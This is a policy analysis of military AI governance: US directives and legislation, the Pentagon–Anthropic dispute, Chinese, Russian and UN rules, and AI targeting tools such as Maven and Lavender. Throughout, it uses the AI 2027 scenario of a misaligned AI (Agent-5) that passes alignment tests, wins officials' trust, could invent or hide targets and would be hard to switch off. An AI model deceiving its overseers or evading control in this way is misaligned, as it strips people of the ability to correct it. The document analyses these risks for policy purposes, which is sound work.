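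Some of its terms would count against Agent-5. The AI that agencies adopt must be "steerable", meaning that people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives, and "controllable", meaning that they can monitor and correct it. Together these terms nearly require that the AI be aligned. Agent-5 isn't, but the officials in AI 2027 have test results indicating that it is, so they could sign a statement of compliance in good faith.

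The White House also defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which seems to exclude AIs. A president would have to get around that definition to make Agent-5 a commander, but not to have the generals follow its advice.

The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. As of early December there is no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. The Pentagon may have finished the update without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so some of the rules for military AI may stay secret.

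Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to question whether the deadline left enough time to study the risks, especially the risk that autonomous weapons would hit American troops (Gallego 2026). An accident could lead another country to withdraw permission to use its bases or airspace. He warned that this increases the danger that an adversary will deliberately cause an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, called speed without proper testing "a catastrophe waiting to happen", according to Puresource News.

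Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the rewrite because he trusts the military to put reliability first. That trust is reasonable for ordinary faults, since no army wants a drone that attacks its own side, and trials will often expose one that does. But an army that insists on reliability could still buy Agent-5, which does its work well for years.

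The directive must now also be reviewed every year. According to CSIS, it never had a fixed revision cycle before. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that new inventions can make an AI policy outdated within six months and that the United States has to consider what its adversaries are introducing. Annual reviews could add protections as new dangers appear, but they would also give officials a regular opportunity to relax the rules because a rival had moved ahead.

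### What Congress might make permanent

Congress could put limits on military AI that a defence secretary couldn't rewrite. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law, and included some such limits. Liang reports that the draft would turn the directive's review process into law and specify some of what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its operation, and the system would need a fail-safe that allows manual control. It would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

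The draft would cover more of the planning process than the directive does. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it doesn't specify how much judgment a planner must exercise. An officer who read Agent-5's plan carefully and agreed with it might satisfy this rule. The records would be more useful, because investigators could compare the AI's stated reasons with the evidence it had at the time. They would need a way to do this without relying on Agent-5 or a copy of it.

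Manual control is useful only if people still know how to exercise it. Another part of the draft, based on a bill by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the retention of essential military skills. A force that had let Agent-5 direct its drones for two years could take back control and find that few of its officers had ever directed a battle without it.

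The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, an idea Hegseth has since taken up by proposing an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports new deadlines for that command in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The draft would also have an independent testing office confirm that autonomous systems work as expected, but the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. So the senators want both more human control and more autonomous weapons. These aims are compatible for a weapon that a few people can supervise, but they begin to conflict once thousands of drones are reacting to one another.

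The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version on 5 June. It would tell the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leave most decisions to the department. Liang judged in the summer that it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law, because both chambers must agree on one text. Negotiators can drop provisions that appear in only one chamber's draft. Presidents signed each of the last five annual acts in the second half of December, and if Congress keeps to that calendar, it will not settle the final wording until the end of the year.

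### Nuclear weapons

American policy on human control is most explicit for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The defence authorization act for 2025 then made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. The act states a principle but doesn't prohibit any particular system, so it is weaker than a ban.

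Guidance that accompanied President Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security did prohibit agencies from using AI to remove the human from those critical actions. The White House rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance in June 2026, apparently including the ban. NSPM-11 calls for new rules on how agencies govern their AI but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. These changes don't mean the Trump administration intends to automate a launch. Wondrasek notes that successive administrations have insisted on human control of nuclear weapons, and that separate procedures built around human authorisation govern their use.

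The Senate draft would prohibit by law the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed a similar ban in 2023. The draft leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June proposal to also ban using AI to choose nuclear targets.

These rules would change little in the AI 2027 scenario, where Agent-5 never needs to launch a nuclear weapon. It threatens the nuclear balance with interceptors that could stop an attack and undersea drones that follow missile submarines. A president could keep sole control of the launch order but lose the ability to carry it out. The rules would also do little to stop a president from acting on a false warning from an AI, because the president would still be making the decision, as the law requires.

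### The dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, objected. Its terms ruled out using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and it rejected contract changes that would have removed those safeguards. The disagreement began quietly in February. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) describes it as soon becoming a confrontation over who sets the limits for machines in war.

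Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, but argued that current AI was not reliable enough for them. He also argued that AI could assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law hadn't caught up. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, but that it would not accept a private company deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. CNN reports that Hegseth called Amodei an "ideological lunatic".

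The Pentagon's argument about democracy is strong. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and it would be dangerous for an army to need a supplier's permission in wartime. But "lawful" is a weak limit when no law bans autonomous weapons and the main rule against carelessness with them is a policy that the Pentagon is rewriting. The public argument was also as much about reliability as authority. An article in Lawfare treats Anthropic as a contractor warning its customer that a product was unfit for a particular use, and describes the government's punishment of the company as alarming. It adds that private companies shouldn't have to guard against misuse of military AI.

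When the talks failed at the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Brennan Center recounts that the Pentagon also labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views and had exceeded its powers. Later that month a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures while the case continued. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. The dispute was still unresolved in June when, according to Puresource News, Horowitz told reporters that it had clearly shaped the parts of NSPM-11 about companies.

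The memorandum orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent them from using it. A company also may not make material changes to the system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The wording could arguably cover trained refusals as well as remote off switches, because training a model to refuse certain military tasks might count as preventing its use.

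Other companies have accepted broader terms. Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon permits "any lawful government purpose", according to press reports that Fudan University summarises. It includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations. According to the Fudan analysis, it is also harder for any one supplier to enforce its own limits when the Pentagon uses several at once, because the Pentagon can turn to another.

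### Who can switch a military AI off?

The government's lawyers suggested in court that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the company may never have had that power. Anthropic answered that it could do neither once the military was running the model on its own classified systems. Its main leverage was that it could refuse to sign the next contract or supply the next model.

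The government also found it hard to stop using Claude. Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. American forces went to war with Iran the next day, and NOTUS relays reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. So the government kept relying in combat on the AI of a company it was publicly denouncing, even though Claude wasn't resisting anyone and competing products were available. Removing an AI that had arranged for officials to depend on it would presumably take longer.

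NSPM-11 could make a misaligned AI harder to stop. The developer might well be the first to notice the problem, as OpenBrain's safety researchers are in AI 2027, because it can study the model's training and internal activity. If the developer discovered after deployment that a model was sabotaging its users, it would have to persuade the government to switch the model off or approve a repair. During a crisis with China, officials might suspect the company of acting for political reasons, particularly after a dispute like the one with Anthropic.

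But a company's off switch is also dangerous. If OpenBrain could change the military's AI remotely, Agent-4 or a chief executive planning a coup might be able to do so too. The off switch that Forethought proposes, which works without the AI's cooperation, would avoid this problem if the military alone could use it. Directive 3000.09 partly provides for such a switch by requiring that people be able to disengage or deactivate a weapon's AI if it behaves in unintended ways, but it doesn't apply to the planning software that officers might find hardest to do without.

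The preference for several suppliers could make it easier for the military to stop using a particular AI. The Pentagon could replace Claude because other companies had models nearly as good. The generals in AI 2027 have no such replacement for Agent-5, so if they turned it off they would have to face China without a comparable AI.

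## What do China, Russia and international rules allow?

In AI 2027, China's leaders hear the same argument from their AI that American generals hear from Agent-5, and both sides accept it. The generals would have had less to fear if they had known that Chinese rules kept people in command. But China and Russia publish much less than the United States about how they control military AI. An international agreement could partly make up for that secrecy, but in November 2026 a United Nations conference in Geneva postponed the question of binding rules on autonomous weapons for two more years.

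### "Intelligentized" warfare

China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, so outsiders rely on military journals, speeches and purchase notices. Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) describe modern war as changing in three stages, driven first by machines, then by computers and networks, and next by AI. In the last stage, which they call "intelligentized" warfare, militaries would use AI in everything from sensors to supply to command, and the side with the better algorithms would decide faster. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of warfare as approaching.

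Elsa Kania, an American scholar who reads Chinese military sources, found in her 2017 study *Battlefield Singularity* that some PLA thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human minds. The program AlphaGo had impressed them by beating a champion at the board game Go in 2016, which seemed to show that a machine could outdo people at strategy. Similarly, the generals in AI 2027 trust Agent-5 because it wins every wargame.

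Other Chinese experts are more doubtful. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of their journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of the writers worried that AI was untrustworthy, that the PLA lacked good data to train it on, and that its networks weren't ready. China last fought a major war in 1979, so it has little combat experience to check an AI's advice against.

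The PLA has tested an AI commander in simulations. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2024 that researchers at a college of China's National Defence University had built a program to play the supreme commander in wargames, because senior officers had too little time to take part. The program ran whole simulated campaigns without human help, but the researchers kept it in the laboratory because only the Party's leadership may command the real army.

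### The Party and the gun

The Communist Party's claim to absolute control of the army goes back to Mao Zedong, who said in 1938 that the Party must command the gun. Political officers serve alongside commanders, and Party committees share in important decisions. Xi Jinping has the final say as chairman of the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation into Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general, and the army's newspaper accused him of undermining the chairman's authority.

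A leadership this suspicious of its generals would probably be suspicious of an AI too, unless it thought obedient machines were safer. Political officers can watch how an officer behaves, ask colleagues about him and look into his finances, but they have no comparable way to investigate an AI's loyalties. China's civilian rules already require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", but a misaligned AI could appear to comply by giving the right answers.

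The PLA's purchases suggest that it wants AI for many jobs. A 2021 Georgetown study, *Harnessed Lightning*, examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and found that the PLA and state arms companies were buying systems for intelligence analysis, autonomous vehicles, maintenance and information warfare. In October 2025 Reuters described military tenders and research papers that mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers at one university wrote that a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours.

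Chinese troops also displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during a 2024 exercise in Cambodia, and uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines took part in the September 2025 parade in Beijing. These events don't show how much the machines can decide for themselves. The tenders and papers are better evidence of interest in AI planning, but they don't prove that Chinese commanders use it in operations.

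### The weapons China would ban

In April 2018 China told the Geneva talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its position paper listed five characteristics of such weapons: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped once they start, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China still used these characteristics to define "unacceptable" weapons. It considered other autonomous weapons acceptable if people could suspend them and they complied with the laws of war.

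If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, the ban covers almost nothing an army would want to buy. Israel's Harpy drone would be allowed because it attacks only radars. The definition comes closer to describing a misaligned AI, which might also learn unexpected things and refuse to stop. But DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI in AI 2027, chooses its targets carefully and its owners believe they can switch it off, so China could put it in command of its army without violating its own policy.

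### The Biden–Xi statement

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. They also stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar nuclear commitment, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. The statement was a notable step for China, which two months earlier had declined to endorse a broader declaration on military AI that about 60 countries supported in Seoul.

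The statement doesn't define human control or provide for inspections or penalties. It applies to the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could still let AI detect attacks, rank targets or draft the options a president sees.

The statement also has no expiry date and no withdrawal procedure. Biden left office two months after making it, and Donald Trump has no legal duty to keep his predecessor's promise, although American law has endorsed a similar principle since 2025. The statement therefore holds only as long as both leaders choose to honour it. They have good reason to, since neither would want to give up the launch decision. For the same reason, the statement is weak evidence that they would accept limits on drones or war planning.

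### Russia leaves the details to each state

Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for weapons with AI in 2022, and Russian diplomats cite it as proof that the armed forces keep such weapons under human control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 meeting in Geneva, records the Russian delegate calling human control important for complying with the laws of war but saying each state should choose how to exercise it. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does.

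A Russian general could meet this standard by approving an AI's plan for a whole campaign, because Russia would decide for itself whether that counted as control. In earlier papers for the talks, Russia defined lethal autonomous weapons as uncrewed devices other than munitions. This definition could exclude one-way attack drones such as the V2U, the Russian weapon that reportedly comes closest to full autonomy.

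Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. Moscow has made wartime exceptions to that kind of rule, as with the Soviet Perimeter system, though that system left the launch to human officers.

### Oversight, judgment and care

Britain and NATO have set standards for military AI that sound much like the American one. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, compares the three in an article about officers who work with allies' targeting software.

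| | Standard | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Britain, 2024 | "Appropriate human oversight" | AI across the defence ministry |
| NATO, 2021, revised 2024 | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Military uses of AI in general |

All three depend on the word "appropriate". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites Red Cross material that describes the term in the American policy as flexible, rather than a fixed standard for every situation.

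The wording still makes some difference, because "judgment" suggests that a person forms a view about an attack, while "oversight" could mean watching a system that assesses the attack itself. Britain's phrase is looser in that respect, though its wider policy calls for "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. That policy accepts that control may sometimes consist of setting a weapon's limits in advance. NATO's principle doesn't specify whose judgment it means, but it requires a person to remain responsible for the result.

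The British and NATO standards apply to planning software as well as weapons, so they would cover Agent-5 as an adviser, which the Pentagon's directive probably would not. A British officer who used Agent-5 would have to arrange some kind of oversight. But the officials in AI 2027 do oversee Agent-5, in the sense that they read and approve its advice.

Allies may end up following the American standard whatever their own documents require. An article in The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by another country's AI. Australia hasn't published a standard for this decision. The article argues that, in practice, Australian officers work to whichever standard the ally has built into the tool.

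### The draft treaty text

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 the parties told a group of experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to a document from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The mandate left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

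The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person sets the target's parameters beforehand, so the definition would cover the Harpy. The draft would bar states from using a weapon if they could not anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require.

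The draft's central requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement, and people should be able to deactivate it in time. Agent-5 could hardly run a war within those limits. However, the draft uses "should", which leaves more room for exceptions than "must".

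In September 2025, 42 states announced that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. Brazil delivered the statement. Stop Killer Robots put the 42 at about a third of the convention's parties in *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, including 66 parties. Those 66 were a narrow majority of the parties, but the convention requires every party to agree.

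The text also went further on human control. Reaching Critical Will reported that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, moved the requirement for human control from the part restating existing law to the part on rules specific to autonomous weapons. This gave states that thought existing law was enough more reason to dispute the wording.

### What the great powers took out

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the agreement. But American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours rewriting the text on the last day, according to a *Washington Post* investigation relayed by IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed requirements that autonomous weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. They also removed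 references to explaining and tracing an AI's decisions.

Several of the provisions that the United States deleted resemble ones in the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, as Tan (2026) points out in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The most likely explanation for the deletions is that Washington wants to keep these rules as policies it can change by itself. Washington was due to rewrite the directive that same month.

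The experts also replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". On a strict reading, the new phrase no longer specifies that people exercise the control. In a United Nations transcript, the Greek delegate preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the surrounding text made clear that humans were in control. Turkey stated for the record that the references to control set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

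The definition in the Geneva text is stricter than American policy. In another United Nations transcript, from before the text was adopted, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", whatever its purpose or main function. The Pentagon classifies a weapon by its intended use. Anduril's Altius, which can fly a whole mission by itself but has an operator watching, would therefore be harder to exclude from the Geneva definition than from the Pentagon's.

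Supporters of a treaty were disappointed but still thought progress was possible. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiations. China welcomed the report and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate for the next stage. It didn't commit itself to a binding treaty, so it could leave most of the objecting to Russia and the United States.

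### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's parties met in November to decide whether to begin treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s reporting. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

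Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that supports a treaty, followed the drafting through the last night. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a proposal at about two in the morning called for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". It left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

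The parties agreed to continue the talks until 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

Countries that usually oppose Russia also resisted binding rules. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel did so, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions. Britain has its own standards for human oversight, but it evidently isn't eager to see such standards become law.

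### If a rival seemed about to delegate

None of these rules would legally stop a state from putting AI in command if it thought its rival was about to do so. Leaders can set aside a joint statement, ministries can rewrite their own policies, and the Geneva text creates no obligations. States might leave even a binding treaty if they feared a rival enough. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, because they feared a Russian attack and Russia had never joined.

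A country has to give a year's notice to leave the convention on conventional weapons. The generals in AI 2027 have only a few months, so they would have to break such a treaty. They might not get caught, because inspectors can't check a drone's software the way they check missiles. Even treaties that inspectors can verify don't always last. The last one limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. It recommends research on verification and discusses measures that build trust by sharing information instead of limiting weapons.

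Rules could have more influence before a crisis. In the worked game on rivalry, at some levels of risk each state does whatever it expects the other to do, so a believable promise could lead both to hold back. But the promise has to be specific enough for a rival to notice a breach. Promises of "appropriate" oversight, or of forms of control that each state chooses for itself, aren't specific enough.

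A treaty that made some autonomous weapons unlawful could also give people inside a country legal grounds to refuse to help build them. An AI company that had accepted "any lawful use" of its models could decline without claiming to overrule an elected government, and military lawyers and allies could object on the same grounds. People in China and Russia would have much less freedom to refuse, so American officials might worry that a treaty would restrain their own forces more than their rivals', particularly if nobody could verify compliance.

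The Geneva talks also concern weapons that choose and attack targets, which leaves out most of what Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 do in AI 2027. The deleted requirement for people to review AI-selected targets would have come closest to covering a planning system. Even if it were restored, the two AIs could run the factories and write the war plans, as long as an officer on each side looked over the targets before approving them.

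## How much planning and targeting have armed forces already given to AI?

Armed forces now rely on AI for much of their target-finding and a growing share of their planning, but a person still formally approves nearly every documented strike. Most of these systems are on the second rung of the ladder of delegation, where AI plans and a human approves. The evidence about them is uneven, because armies say little about software they are using in a war and the companies that make it have an incentive to promote it.

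| System | What the AI does | What a person does | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System (United States) | Labels possible targets and ranks weapons for a strike | Chooses the target and orders the strike | The Pentagon, the manufacturer and the press |
| Agent Network (United States) | Scans intelligence and drafts options | Picks an option | The Pentagon |
| Lavender and the Gospel (Israel) | Mark people and buildings as possible targets | Approves each target | Unnamed officers, partly disputed by the army |
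| Self-guiding drones (Ukraine and Russia) | Steer the last stretch of an attack | Chooses the target beforehand | Manufacturers, soldiers and researchers |
| V2U drone (Russia) | Reportedly finds and attacks targets alone | Launches it | Ukrainian intelligence |

### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on it but withdrew after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the resulting software as a single map that combines satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other feeds. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to it by 2024.

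Maven's image-recognition software draws yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can select a box, and Maven then compares the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said this used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving information between them by hand. Maven is on the second rung because it recommends which aircraft should hit which target, while tools on the lowest rung only show officers the battlefield.

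In a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. Exercises are easier than war, but the difference in staffing is so large that Maven would save a great deal of labour even if it did much worse in combat.

According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS says the software has improved a lot since then, but the Pentagon has not published a newer figure, so Maven's current accuracy is hard to judge.

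By March 2026 every American combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in each part of the world, was using Maven, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users. That estimate is shaky because it extrapolates from a reported 20,000 in May 2025, using Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

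On 9 March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), this status gives a program its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, and requires the Army, Navy and other services to start organising training and maintenance. Maven had spread quickly without this status, but permanent funding makes it much harder for a later defence secretary to drop the program.

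### AI in the Iran war

It is well established that Maven played a large part in the US war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The United States hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons to use against them. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Central Command confirmed within a week that it was using a range of AI tools to manage its data.

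The role of Anthropic's Claude is less certain. Palantir had built Claude into Maven to provide the features that work with text. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a more modest role, quickly scanning and summarising documents. Sources told CBS News only that the military was "likely" using Anthropic's AI in the war.

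Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, also say that AI mostly helps the military with unknown or moving targets. Fixed targets, such as bases, come from lists that people have compiled over decades. Many of the first day's targets were probably on those lists, in which case AI did more to rank them and match them with weapons than to find them. The claim that Claude suggested 1,000 targets may have started as a report that the military struck 1,000 targets with Maven's help.

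A misaligned AI that searched a whole country for targets could invent some and hide others. One that sorted a list made by people would have less freedom, but its ordering could still determine what an air force hits while the air force has the advantage of surprise.

The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited an AI tool other than Maven with saving many aircraft, according to Seck (2026) in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*. Technical experts also sat with the staff of Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, and prototyped dozens of small apps for them during the war, according to Vincent (2026) in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*.

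### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base next door. A preliminary military investigation found that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026).

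Many people blamed AI at first, but later reporting has mostly pointed to human mistakes. Albergotti's sources say analysts overlooked new walls and a separate entrance in satellite pictures, and either missed public information about the school or didn't add it to the database. At least one analyst raised concerns as early as 2019. In a letter, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) complains that the military nevertheless kept revalidating the building as a target. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report relayed by The Decoder, investigators found two central failures: a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that didn't share information.

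The military's databases also contained warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed these warnings in the rush to provide targets, and two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that an independent investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April. By early July, the Pentagon had still not asked for the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. In October it planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). As of early December, there is no sign that it has published the report.

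No public evidence shows that AI chose the school, but AI's part in the strike remains partly unknown. Just Security says the investigation was reportedly looking at an AI-assisted targeting system as well as at human error. Maven may have moved the base up the list or matched the missile to it. Reviewers could also have asked for a computer to compare old and new satellite images, which might have revealed the changes, but Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone did.

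AI may have contributed indirectly by making the pace possible. A staff that can process 1,000 targets in a day needs 1,000 recently checked entries, and the checking evidently hadn't kept up. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that misunderstandings about AI in the Iran strikes obscure how fast armed forces are giving up deliberation for speed.

The strike could also lead armies to use more AI. Albergotti points out that an internet search might have prevented it, and that software can take in far more information than human analysts. If the investigation blames people and disconnected databases, the obvious remedy is to connect the databases and have AI check them. That would probably be an improvement, but it would also make officers more dependent on AI for what they know about a target.

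### Agents that draft the options

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems. The agents turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, as suppliers, and the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners. It states that the agents do not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders make every decision.

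This is the second rung again, but the AI does more of the work than in Maven's basic targeting process, where a user starts by picking a target on the screen. The announcement describes what the Pentagon intends, so it is weak evidence of how the agents perform or how often commanders reject their suggestions.

In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official outside the program said that many defence offices are starting to deploy agents and that staff can build their own. The official was enthusiastic, but also said that tracking each agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official was describing an ordinary management problem, but it would also make a misaligned agent harder to notice among thousands that nobody was following closely.

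Another program, Thunderforge, uses agents to plan missions and simulate them for the Pacific and European commands. *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a claim that, in independent tests, planning teams analyzed a mission 36% faster than teams without the software, with results at least as good. The claim appeared alongside promotion for an eBook by Scale AI, which supplies the agents, so it deserves some caution. Even if the claim is accurate, the gain is much smaller than the tenfold gains that people report for targeting. Planning a campaign may be harder to speed up than finding a truck in a photograph, partly because people still have to agree on its goals.

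In March, Albergotti judged that language models were a long way from being able to make targeting decisions, and found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to remove people from the process altogether. The second observation is more reassuring, since models have improved quickly since then. According to people who know Palantir's plans, the company expects models to do more, including suggesting strategies and perhaps choosing targets autonomously.

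### Israel's target lists

The most detailed account of how little human approval can involve comes from reporting on Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers involved in the war. They described a system called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

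The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and then authorised its wide use. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed by mistake. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man had gone home, where his family was likely to be.

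The Israeli army replied that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own orders.

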